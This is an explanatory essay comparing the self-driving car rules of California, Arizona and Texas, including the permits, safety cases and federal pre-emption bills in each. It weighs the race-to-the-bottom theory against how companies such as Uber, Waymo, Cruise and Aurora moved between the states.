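# Self-driving car rules in California, Arizona and Texas compared

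## Why do states set the rules for self-driving cars, and what would a race to the bottom look like?

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is switched on. No federal standard in the United States sets how well such a system must drive, so most of the rules on when and where these cars may operate come from the states. California requires a company to get permits from state agencies before it tests cars or sells rides. Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to self-driving cars by order in 2015. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let the cars operate without a permit and barred cities and state agencies from adding rules.

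Differences like these raise an old worry that states in a federal system may weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep companies, until residents have less protection than they would choose. Economists and lawyers call this a race to the bottom.

### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. Level 0 has no sustained automation. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but a person is still the driver and must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 system does all the driving in limited conditions, but a person must take over when it signals. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed for. If something fails, a Level 4 car must bring itself to a minimal risk condition,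 which is a reasonably safe state such as a full stop. Level 5 would drive anywhere a human could. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems, and the robotaxis in this history are mostly Level 4.

The automation level describes what the system is designed to do, regardless of who is in the car. A Level 4 test car often has a safety driver, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the road and takes over when needed. Without that person, the car is driverless, even if staff assist it remotely.

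Testing is operation by the developer to improve or prove the system, and deployment is operation for public or commercial use. This distinction is separate from whether the car has a safety driver, since a company can test driverless cars and can carry paying passengers with a safety driver aboard. So "the state allows self-driving cars" can mean several different things, and a comparison of states has to specify which.

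### The car and its driver

In the United States, the federal government has long regulated vehicle safety, while the states have regulated drivers. Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes safety standards for new vehicles, covering features such as brakes, lights and crash protection. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA does not approve models before sale, but it tests samples, investigates defects and can order recalls. States license drivers, write traffic laws, register vehicles and require insurance.

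Under self-certification, American carmakers don't need approval before selling a car, but human drivers must pass a test before they get a license. A state that requires a permit for self-driving cars, as California does, is therefore treating the software as a driver, while a state that accepts the company's word is treating it more like a car.

It makes some sense to regulate self-driving software as both vehicle equipment and a driver. Because it is equipment, NHTSA can find it defective and force a recall. But it also controls when the car yields to a pedestrian, which is the sort of thing a state driving examiner checks. In 2016 NHTSA told Google, whose project became Waymo, that for the design Google had described, it would interpret "driver" in the federal standards as the driving system and not any occupant. That interpretation did not settle who should decide whether the system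 drove well enough.

States set the rules for self-driving cars largely because NHTSA never wrote a standard for driving. The 1966 statute limits state rules through pre-emption, which bars a lower level of government from making its own rules on a subject. If a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical to it. That clause doesn't restrict states where no federal standard exists.

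NHTSA had chances to set national safety standards for self-driving cars. In September 2017 it issued guidance with 12 safety elements, and companies could show how they addressed them by publishing a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities*. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), the agency was still asking the public how to define and assess the safety of a driving system. SEMA News, a trade publication for the car-parts industry, reported that NHTSA thought it premature to issue standards for driving competence. In 2021 the agency did require companies to report crashes. Its next big proposal, the *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2024), was for a voluntary national scheme of evaluation and oversight.

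### Federal rules and bills in late 2026

NHTSA now plans to write the missing standard but is at the very beginning. The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda lists a rulemaking on how to assess driving systems, with a first notice targeted for October 2026. That notice would only ask for comment, and a formal proposal and a final rule would have to follow. According to the entry, "to date there is no uniform approach" to assessing these vehicles. In an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said the agency wants to name the "behavioral competencies" a self-driving car needs, devise objective tests for them, and finish before President Trump's term ends.

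NHTSA has moved faster on removing requirements that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and Morrison told the same interviewer that the mirror requirement could be dropped too. An October proposal would also allow cyan lights that mark a vehicle as driving itself (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal*), but none of these changes would test whether the software drives well.

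Congress could override state rules on self-driving cars, and it has been trying to since 2017. AV START, a Senate bill from that year, never reached the floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* identifies Senator Dianne Feinstein as the source of the opposition. Her state, California, regulates vehicles aggressively and so had a lot to lose from broad federal pre-emption.

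The current bill for cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell released in draft in January 2026. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving vehicles and would require regulators to write a safety standard very different from any before it. Torque News, a car-news site, reports that NHTSA would oversee design, construction and performance, while states would handle traffic law, registration and insurance. Much of what California's permits examine would then probably fall under federal authority.

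Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill in February, with an industry group that represents Waymo pushing for it and unions opposing it. The vote was 12 to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) noted that Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, while predicting that a bipartisan law would eventually come.

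Federal legislation on self-driving trucks got further. On May 22 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with a section on self-driving commercial vehicles. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, by the lawyers Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), summarizes the section, though despite the title only the committee had passed the bill. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a documented "safety case", that their trucks perform at least as safely as human-driven ones. The lawyers describe the pre-emption clause as a clarification that existing federal pre-emption on truck safety also covers self-driving trucks. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) describes a provision that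 would block states from setting safeguards. The two accounts differ more in tone than in substance, because extending the existing pre-emption to self-driving trucks would stop states from regulating their safety.

The bill then stalled, leaving the states in charge for now. *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Congress extended the current transport law to December 11, 2026. In November, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) said that the full House had never debated the new bill and was unlikely to do so before the next Congress. Rick Larsen, the Democrat in line to chair the committee, wants to use the bill as the starting point in 2027.

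### The race to the bottom and its critics

The classic statement of the race-to-the-bottom argument is *Federalism and Corporate Law*, a 1974 paper on company law by William Cary, a Columbia law professor who had chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. An American company can incorporate in any state, no matter where it does business, and that state's law governs the relation between its managers and its shareholders. Managers had great influence over where to incorporate, and Delaware earned substantial revenue from incorporations. Cary argued that Delaware therefore wrote the law managers liked at the shareholders' expense, and that other states had to match it or lose incorporations. He proposed federal minimum standards.

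Ralph Winter, then a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies under bad law. Managers who need capital would therefore seek out good law, and competition between states might improve the law. His argument depends on the people at risk being able to pay less or take their money elsewhere. Robotaxi passengers can do this to some extent by taking another cab, but pedestrians can't.

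Richard Revesz made the broader case about pollution in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), arguing that a state that accepts somewhat dirtier air in return for jobs may be giving its residents what they want. He drew on a 1988 model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in which many communities compete for mobile capital and each chooses a tax on that capital and a pollution standard. A looser standard attracts capital and raises wages. In the basic version, each community stops loosening its standard when the extra wages no longer outweigh what residents would pay to avoid the extra pollution, so no race occurs. This result does not hold if, for instance, a community relies on taxing the capital, because it then has a revenue motive to admit too much. Revesz added that a federal minimum standard for pollution would leave states free to compete on something else,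 such as taxes or worker safety.

Revesz allowed for federal rules where pollution crosses a state line. Robotaxi crashes mostly injure people in the state that wrote the rules, so this reply is stronger for city robotaxis than for power plants. It is weaker for long-distance trucks, which often cross state lines. The knowledge gained from testing also spreads to other states. If Arizonans bear the risk of early testing and Californians later ride in the improved cars, Arizona has reason to permit too little testing rather than too much.

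In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described how competition can instead raise standards. Federal law let California set stricter car-emission limits than the rest of the country and later let other states adopt them. Carmakers could not give up so large a market. Once they had built cleaner cars for California, strict limits elsewhere cost them less, and national standards rose towards California's. Vogel called this the California effect, in contrast to the Delaware effect.

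It works best when a rule applies to a product and making one version is cheaper than making two. Driving software fits fairly well, since a company has good reason to run much the same code in Phoenix as in Los Angeles. But many of a state's requirements apply only to operating there, such as applying for a permit, filing reports, and answering to an agency that can suspend the service. A company doesn't have to meet those requirements when it operates in another state.

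In the 2026 debate, the warning that companies will leave has come from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who wants a single national framework. "We will simply push it elsewhere," he said at a February hearing, according to Medill on the Hill's *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate* (2026). By "elsewhere" he meant abroad, with China taking the lead. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, he also blamed the patchwork of state laws for slowing the companies down. That fits poorly with Cary's account, in which companies profit from the differences between states.

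Cary wanted federal minimum standards that states could add to. Pre-emption also limits what states can require, and it could leave a gap where NHTSA has written no standard. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that some of the bills before the House in January would "eliminate state and local consumer laws" that protect road users.

### Three tests

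The race-to-the-bottom argument rests on three claims, each of which could be wrong on its own: companies move because of rules, states loosen their rules in response, and roads become less safe as a result.

The first question is whether companies move in response to state rules. A company can be incorporated in only one state at a time, but it can run cars in ten at once, so "moving" includes where it sends its test fleet and where it first removes the safety driver. Good evidence would be a company that stops work in one state when a rule restricts it and soon starts the same work in a state with laxer rules. Uber's transfer of test cars from San Francisco to Arizona in 2016 is the obvious candidate. Evidence against would be companies that stay in California and pay the cost of its permits, or that choose cities for their weather, street layout or number of customers. A company's own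 explanation deserves some suspicion, because threatening to leave is an easy way to lobby.

States might loosen their rules even if companies hardly move. Kirsten Engel, a law professor, surveyed state environmental officials in the 1990s and found that worry about losing industry influenced standards in a substantial share of states, although studies of where firms built plants had found that the standards mattered little. For self-driving cars, good evidence of a race to the bottom would be a state dropping a requirement after a company leaves or threatens to leave, with officials citing a rival state as the reason. A state that starts with few rules isn't enough, because a race requires other states to loosen theirs in response. A regulator may also drop a rule because the technology has improved, so not every relaxation is a concession to companies. A state tightening its rules while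 rivals stay lax would count against the theory. Residents' views also matter, though they are hard to measure, because the definition depends on what residents would choose. If a state loosened its rules with its voters' informed approval, that would fit Revesz's view better than Cary's.

Safety is the hardest of the three to judge. The ideal evidence for the theory would be more injuries per mile in the laxer state, for the same company on similar roads. A crash that a stricter state's review would probably have prevented would also count, as would a slow official response afterwards. The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 needs examining on both points. Similar crash rates across the states would be only weak evidence against the theory. They could mean that permits add nothing, but they could equally mean that companies build their software to satisfy California and then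 run it everywhere, so that Arizona and Texas benefit from California's rules. Federal recalls complicate the comparison further, because a defect found in one state can lead to a fix in all of them. The federal reporting order also collects crashes but not miles driven, so a rate per mile depends on mileage figures from the companies or from a state that requires them.

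## What must a company do in each state before it removes the driver?

In California, a company has to get three permits in order, complete a minimum number of test miles and persuade officials that its cars are safe. In Arizona and Texas, it files a written statement and a plan for police and fire crews, and no official judges the driving before the cars go on the road.

### California's permits

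California's rules began with SB 1298, a 2012 statute that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver, under certain conditions. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the regulations that followed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first regulations in 2014, for testing with a safety driver. A second set took effect on April 2, 2018, and gave companies a general route to driverless testing and to deployment.

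Under California's 2018 rules, a safety driver needed training, three years of driving experience and a nearly clean record. To test a driverless car, a company had to define the operational design domain, keep a communication link with remote staff, write a plan for police and tell local authorities where and when it would test. To charge for rides, it needed a deployment permit, which required it to certify that its cars could obey traffic laws, so California, too, relied partly on self-certification.

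The rules that the DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, keep the three permits: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment. Companies must now obtain them in that order. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must also complete 50,000 miles at each testing phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The law firm Covington calculates that a driverless car therefore needs at least 100,000 miles of testing before it can enter commercial service. The DMV's account clearly applies the requirement to each phase, although the Assembly's briefing can be read as requiring only the first 50,000 miles. The 2018 rules set no mileage requirement.

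The larger addition is the safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and gives evidence that it is safe. It must cover at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates its substance and can bring in outside experts, whereas NHTSA neither approves nor comments on companies' voluntary self-assessments. Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the company's testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Covington notes that the rules never define that phrase, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. A company must also get its permit modified if it makes any of seven kinds of change, including to its operating days, and a modification can require more mileage and safety-case work.

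Money is a smaller obstacle. SB 1298 requires a company to show $5 million in coverage through insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. Under the 2018 rules, the application fee for a testing permit was $3,600, far less than the cost of a test fleet.

Removing the driver also shifts some of the work to remote staff, whom the 2026 rules regulate in detail for the first time. Remote drivers, and the assistants who send guidance to stuck cars, need training and a valid driver's license. The DMV told California State Assembly staff that the license can be foreign, so the person helping a car in San Francisco may be in another country.

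To carry passengers, a company needs approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies such as Uber. The CPUC runs its own programs for self-driving cars. It has let companies carry passengers for free in test vehicles since 2018, and charge fares since 2020 if they also hold a DMV deployment permit. A robotaxi company needs an ordinary passenger-carrier permit, the CPUC's approval for self-driving service and, if the cars are driverless, a passenger safety plan. The DMV's 2026 rules did not change these requirements.

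### The end of disengagement reports

California's best-known data on self-driving cars came from disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when the system fails and switches off, or when a safety driver has to take over for safety. Every company with a testing permit had to report its disengagements and miles each year. These figures were a poor basis for comparing companies, because a cautious driver or a difficult route produces more disengagements than a relaxed driver on an empty road.

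The 2026 rules drop these reports. In the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the agency explains that commenters had asked it to collect system failures instead, so that companies would not have to report routine takeovers with no bearing on safety. Companies must now report:

- total miles traveled;
- system failures, meaning malfunctions that stop the system from driving reliably;
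- immobilizations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it;
- hard braking during tests on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, if the car brakes at over 5 meters per second squared (about half the force of gravity) for at least half a second and loses at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph).

The new reports may miss some takeovers that the old ones recorded. If the software misjudges a cyclist and the safety driver grabs the wheel, nothing has necessarily malfunctioned, so the takeover may never appear in the state's data. But companies stopped filing the old reports when they moved from testing to deployment and began serving the public. They keep filing all the new ones after that point except the hard-braking reports.

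Companies must now also keep filing crash reports with the state, in the federal format, even if the federal government ends its own reporting requirement. Police can send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, but the notice carries no set penalty.

### Arizona's two orders and its statute

Summaries of Arizona's Executive Order 2015-09, which Governor Doug Ducey signed in August 2015, disagree on whether it required a person in the car. The law firm Snell & Wilmer listed a licensed driver in the car among the order's basic requirements. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* describes a requirement that a licensed person "monitor and operate" the vehicles.

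The order's wording is looser. It required someone to monitor the vehicle and said "an operator shall have the ability to direct the vehicle's movement" if it needed help, but it did not require the operator to be inside. These rules also applied only to "such pilot programs", which the order encouraged universities to set up, so on its face the order did not apply them to a company testing by itself on public roads.

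State officials read it much the same way. In December 2016 the Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) advertised that "there are no special permits or licensing required," as quoted in Phoenix New Times' *New Rules*. By late 2017 Waymo was running some cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat.

Executive Order 2018-04, of March 1, 2018, required a company running a car with no person in it to send ADOT a written statement that the vehicle met the legal requirements and would reach a minimal risk condition if its system failed, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Companies already operating that way had 60 days to comply. Companies certified their own vehicles, although Phoenix New Times called this "a type of licensing system". Cars with a safety driver, including the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe later that month, needed no statement.

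Ducey's chief of staff attributed the new order to federal guidelines from the previous autumn and to how quickly the technology was developing. The governor also gave an economic reason in Yuma News Now's *Governor Ducey Updates Autonomous Vehicle Executive Order*: "Our policies and priorities must adapt to remain competitive in today's economy." This order added a requirement, which doesn't fit the usual account of states competing by loosening their rules.

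The legislature turned most of the order into law in 2021, with one vote against in the Senate and none in the House, according to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*. Under the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), a company must file two documents before it runs a car without a human driver. One is a plan that tells police and other emergency crews how to deal with the car. The other is a statement acknowledging that the car:

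- complies with federal law where federal law applies;
- will reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
- can obey Arizona's traffic laws, with the company liable for citations;
- meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

The statute requires no filing when a licensed driver who can take over is aboard. The Arizona Department of Transportation nevertheless has an application form for this kind of testing, *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, on which companies affirm much the same things. The agency has little room to require more, because the statute forbids it to make "unreasonable or unduly burdensome" rules.

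### Texas, from no filing to a free authorization

Texas began with a statute, *An Act relating to automated motor vehicles* (SB 2205), which took effect in September 2017 and set five conditions. The vehicle had to be able to obey traffic law, carry a recording device, comply with federal law, have a Texas title and registration, and carry the same insurance as any other car. That meant coverage of $30,000 for one person's injuries and $60,000 for all injuries in a crash. A company did not have to tell the state that it met these conditions or that it was operating in the state.

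General Motors and Waymo testified for the bill, and Toyota, AT&T and a manufacturers' association registered their support. No witness opposed it, according to the House Research Organization's *Specifying requirements for the operation of autonomous vehicles* (2017). Supporters wanted regulatory certainty. The analysis also gives two arguments against the bill: that even these five conditions might hold back a young technology, and that the insurance requirement was too low, because a small company that retrofitted cars might be unable to pay the people it injured. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 0 and the House 137 to 1.

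In 2025 the legislature replaced this arrangement with SB 2807. A company now needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) before it carries goods or passengers commercially without a human driver. TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists May 28, 2026 as the start of enforcement. The company must apply online, describe its vehicles and acknowledge six requirements. Five come from the 2017 law with small changes, and the sixth is that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition. The company must also certify that the Texas Department of Public Safety has its plan for emergency crews.

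The authorization is free and does not expire, though the company must report material changes within 30 days. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* says that TxDMV "shall approve" an application once it verifies that the application meets the filing rules. For California's permit, by contrast, the agency reviews the evidence behind the company's claims. The Texas process still gives the state a list of who is operating and an authorization it can withdraw. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

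Robotaxi companies also fall under the state's ride-hailing law, so they need a permit from another agency, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. They must also carry ride-hailing insurance, with $1 million of coverage while a passenger is aboard. That partly answers the 2017 objection about small companies.

The official record explains little about why Texas changed its approach. The statement of intent in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) discusses only a part of the bill unrelated to self-driving vehicles, on whether installing safety equipment could make a trucking firm's contractors its employees.

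### What cities can do

SB 2205 barred both cities and state agencies from regulating self-driving vehicles. SB 2807 now lets TxDMV make rules to run the authorization program, and lets other state agencies regulate self-driving vehicles if they do not discriminate against them. It still prohibits a "political subdivision", such as a city or county, from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the vehicles' operation. Austin and Houston therefore have no more power to license robotaxis than they had in 2017, though their police can still enforce traffic law.

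Arizona's 2021 statute similarly bars counties, cities and towns from imposing taxes, fees or any other requirements on self-driving vehicles or the people who operate them. Public airports are the exception and can charge reasonable fees and choose where the cars wait and pick up passengers.

California's cities have little formal power either, because the DMV and the CPUC make the decisions. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request for commercial service across the city, citing cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The CPUC approved the request that August. SB 915, a 2024 bill to give cities more control, failed.

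Under the 2026 rules, local officials can now close an area to self-driving cars in an emergency, such as a fire, by sending companies an electronic message. A company must then direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. This power does not let a city set conditions for everyday service.

### The rules side by side

These were the main requirements in December 2026.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
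|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV permit | Licensed driver; no filing under the statute | No authorization |
| Driverless testing | Another DMV permit | Statement and emergency plan | Authorization only if the car carries goods or passengers commercially |
| Paid driverless rides | DMV deployment permit and CPUC approval | Statement, emergency plan and ride-hailing rules | Authorization, emergency plan and ride-hailing permit |
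| Basis for judging safety | Safety case that the DMV reviews | Company's own statement | Company's own statement |
| Minimum test miles | 50,000 per phase for cars, 500,000 for trucks | None | None |
| Fee for self-driving permission | Yes | None in the statute | None |
| Insurance | $5 million | State minimum for the vehicle's use | State minimum for the vehicle's use; $1 million with a robotaxi passenger |
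| Regular operating data | Miles, failures, immobilizations, hard braking in tests | None in the statute | None in the statute |
| City rules | Emergency closures only | Barred, except at airports | Barred |

A firm with 20 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 2,000 miles a day and reach 50,000 miles in 25 days. In California, that would complete the phase with safety drivers. The driverless phase would take another 25 days, and the DMV's reviews would add to the total.

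Fifty days of driving is a modest requirement. Companies logged more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Driving 50,000 miles also can't show whether a car is safer than a human driver, since Americans die in crashes about once in every 80 million miles of driving. The mileage step will catch a system that can't handle ordinary traffic, but subtler problems have to be found through the safety case.

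Before a company starts testing in California, it needs a testing permit, trained drivers, a safety case and proof that it can pay $5 million in damages. To remove the drivers, it applies for the driverless permit and adds a plan for emergency crews and its arrangements for remote staff. To sell rides, it applies for a deployment permit and then applies to the CPUC.

In Arizona the same firm could submit its statement and emergency plan and start running driverless cars on the first day. It would have to follow the ride-hailing rules once it took passengers. In Texas it could test with safety drivers without filing anything. Under the statute's wording, it could apparently also test empty driverless cars without filing, as long as they met the six conditions. It would need the authorization, the emergency plan and the ride-hailing permit before it sold a driverless ride.

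### Which requirements grew and which shrank

Most of the changes since 2018 have added requirements. Arizona and Texas at first required nothing from companies in advance, but now require a signed statement and an emergency plan. California, whose rules were already the strictest of the three, added the mileage steps and the safety case.

California and Arizona also loosened some requirements. The biggest change was California's decision to allow heavy trucks. California also dropped disengagement reports. Arizona's 2021 statute exempted cars that no human can drive from needing mirrors, windshields and wipers, although federal standards still applied.

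Until April 2026, California barred self-driving vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its roads, even for testing with a safety driver. Companies can now apply to test and deploy them, eventually with nobody aboard. The DMV still excludes trucks used for household moves and trucks that carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads. Driverless trucks must stay off local streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, unless the street is on a direct route between places such as depots, warehouses and fueling stations.

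California requires a company to test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, but only 100,000 miles in each phase have to be driven in the state. Although California has the strictest rules of the three states, it now lets the company drive the other 800,000 miles in Texas or Arizona, where the rules are lighter and no permit is needed. Twenty trucks that each drive 500 miles a day would finish a phase in 50 days and could spend only 10 of them in California.

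*California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in the trucking trade publication CCJ, says that California "had lost considerable ground" to Texas and Arizona, which already had rules for driverless trucks. The DMV's announcement mentions opening the California market to self-driving freight but does not name any rival state. The California Teamsters, which represents many of the state's truck drivers, has vowed to challenge the rules in court.

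## Which companies moved between the states, and was it because of the rules?

Uber is the clearest case of a company moving because of the rules. It took its cars from San Francisco to Arizona in December 2016 after a dispute over a permit that Arizona didn't require. It is harder to tell whether the rules caused later moves, because most of the companies had other reasons to be in Phoenix or Texas and kept working in California too.

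### Uber's week in San Francisco

Uber launched self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, its home city, on December 14, 2016, without a testing permit. Each car had two employees in the front seats. The permit cost $150 and required proof of insurance, and 20 companies already had one, according to IT Pro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco* (2016). The California DMV ordered Uber to stop the same day. Reuters' *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported that Uber was still refusing two days later.

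Anthony Levandowski, who ran the project, argued that the permit rules did not cover Uber's cars. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars still needed someone to watch them. In SiliconANGLE's *Losing battle over self-driving cars in SF, Uber moves tests to Arizona* (2016), he compares Uber's cars to Teslas running Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that needed no permit. The wording of the definition gave his argument some support, but developers put safety drivers in test cars because the software isn't ready to drive alone, so his reading would have exempted almost every car the testing permit was meant for.

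Uber may have wanted to avoid the crash and disengagement reports that the permit required, because California published them. The $150 fee would not have deterred a company of its size. People had seen Uber's cars run red lights on the first day, and the company admitted that the cars had a "problem" with bike lanes. In public, Uber argued instead about the definition of an autonomous vehicle.

On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The DMV said it had issued the registrations improperly because they did not identify the cars as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber replied that it remained "100 percent committed to California". The next morning the company loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California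 demands permit*).

Governor Ducey had invited Uber. "Arizona welcomes Uber self-driving cars with open arms and wide open roads," he said that day, and he criticized California for "more bureaucracy and more regulation". The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the state's "favorable climate" and the fact that it required no special permits as reasons to come.

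### Uber was already in Arizona

Ducey's spokeswoman said at the time that the cars were joining a program Uber already had in Arizona, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*. Uber had been working with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015, and its cars had been on public roads around Phoenix since August 2016.

Emails that The Guardian obtained through public records requests and reported on in March 2018 show how closely Governor Ducey's staff had worked with Uber. Shortly before the August tests, Uber's head of public policy told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that they were about to start. He asked for someone "discreet" to give the Phoenix police a "heads up", according to CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny*. Ducey's office said it was "categorically false" that the testing was secret and pointed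 to news stories from 2016. Arizona law didn't require Uber or the state to tell the public. The request suggests that Uber wanted a quiet start, but it doesn't show that the state hid its policy, which Ducey had announced in 2015 at an event with Uber.

Ducey's relationship with Uber also extended beyond self-driving cars. Early in his term he told a state agency to stop citing Uber drivers under the taxi laws, and he later signed a law legalizing ride-hailing, according to VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber*. His office tweeted a message Uber had suggested about the company's food-delivery service. By the time California revoked the registrations, Uber already had a friendly governor and a working test site in Arizona. The permit dispute therefore explains why those 16 cars left San Francisco that week, but not why Uber was in Arizona.

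Uber later relented and had a California permit by November 2017, according to The Verge Today (2017). In early 2018 it was testing in California, Arizona, Pittsburgh and Toronto. Its largest operation was in Arizona, with about 200 vehicles and hundreds of employees, according to Auto Rental News' *Arizona Suspends Uber's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), so most of the fleet was added after the original 16 cars arrived. After one of the Arizona cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018, Uber let its California permit lapse at the end of the month. It sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in 2020.

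### Waymo and Nuro went to Arizona and came back

Waymo was testing in Arizona before Uber's trucks arrived. California's rules hadn't forced it out, because its cars still had safety drivers, which California also allowed. The rules mattered more in late 2017, when Waymo removed the safety drivers from some cars near Phoenix, months before California generally allowed driverless testing. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020, almost three years before California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco.

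Waymo kept testing in California during those years. In December 2019 it was the only company with a permit for driverless testing there, according to The Verge Today (2019). CBT News reports that Waymo logged more than 13 million test miles in the state between 2014 and 2023 and obtained seven approvals before it could charge for driverless rides.

The table uses Waymo's own figures to show its cumulative driverless miles, in millions, added up by state. The 2024 figures come from a report in The Verge Today.

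| | Through June 2024 | Through December 2025 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (Bay Area and Los Angeles) | 6.8 | 91.4 | 149.5 |
| Arizona (Phoenix) | 15.4 | 68.6 | 92.1 |
| Texas (Austin) | 0.01 | 10.7 | 21.1 |

In mid-2024 Arizona had more than two-thirds of Waymo's driverless miles, but by mid-2026 California had 55%. In the first half of 2026 Waymo added about 58 million miles in California, compared with 24 million in Phoenix and 10 million in Austin. The Austin figure is probably a little low for Texas as a whole, because Waymo's page gives no separate mileage for Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, which Waymo also serves, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026).

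Nuro, a California company that began with delivery vehicles, took a similar path. In 2019 it had pilot programs in Arizona and Texas, while California did not yet allow commercial deliveries by self-driving vehicles. California changed that rule in December 2019, and Nuro said it would apply for a permit. It has since turned to robotaxis and chosen the Bay Area as its first market, according to AutoConnectedCar (2026). In May 2026 it had nearly 100 test vehicles in several American markets, but in California it still lacked permission to sell rides or to carry passengers without a driver. Uber is its partner in the robotaxi service, and is therefore preparing to bring self-driving cars back to San Francisco, where it withdrew them in 2016.

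### Cruise restarted elsewhere

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits for driverless cars after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Within days it halted driverless operations in every state, including Arizona and Texas, where officials hadn't told it to stop. It started again in Phoenix in spring 2024 and then in Dallas and Houston, with people driving or supervising the cars.

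Cruise's decision to go to Phoenix first looks like Uber's move, but the rules explain less of it. Cruise still had its California permit for testing with a safety driver, so it could have restarted supervised driving in San Francisco. It did bring a few cars back to Silicon Valley that autumn. Cruise more likely chose Phoenix first because California officials distrusted the company, which they had accused of misrepresenting the crash.

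The restart ended after General Motors stopped funding Cruise in late 2024, and in February 2025 the company confirmed that the passenger service would not return, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors now uses the technology in Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system. Pony.ai, another developer that had lost a California permit after a crash and later regained it, also moved its operations out of the state, but to China rather than Arizona or Texas, according to the Assembly's briefing.

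### Trucks had no choice

California banned testing self-driving heavy trucks on public roads, so developers had to test them elsewhere. Aurora had been testing cars in California since 2017. Hawkins reported in *Aurora will test its fleet of self-driving cars and semi trucks* that the company took test vehicles to Texas in July 2020. Aurora began hauling freight there without drivers in May 2025. Kodiak, whose office is in Mountain View, California, started driverless work in Texas in January 2025.

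The ban is only part of the explanation even here, because Aurora took cars to Texas as well as trucks, and California allowed the cars. Texas also has a lot of freight. Aurora's routes include one between Dallas and Laredo, the main truck crossing from Mexico, and one between Fort Worth and El Paso. These long highway trips between freight centers suit a system that can handle a highway but not yet every city street.

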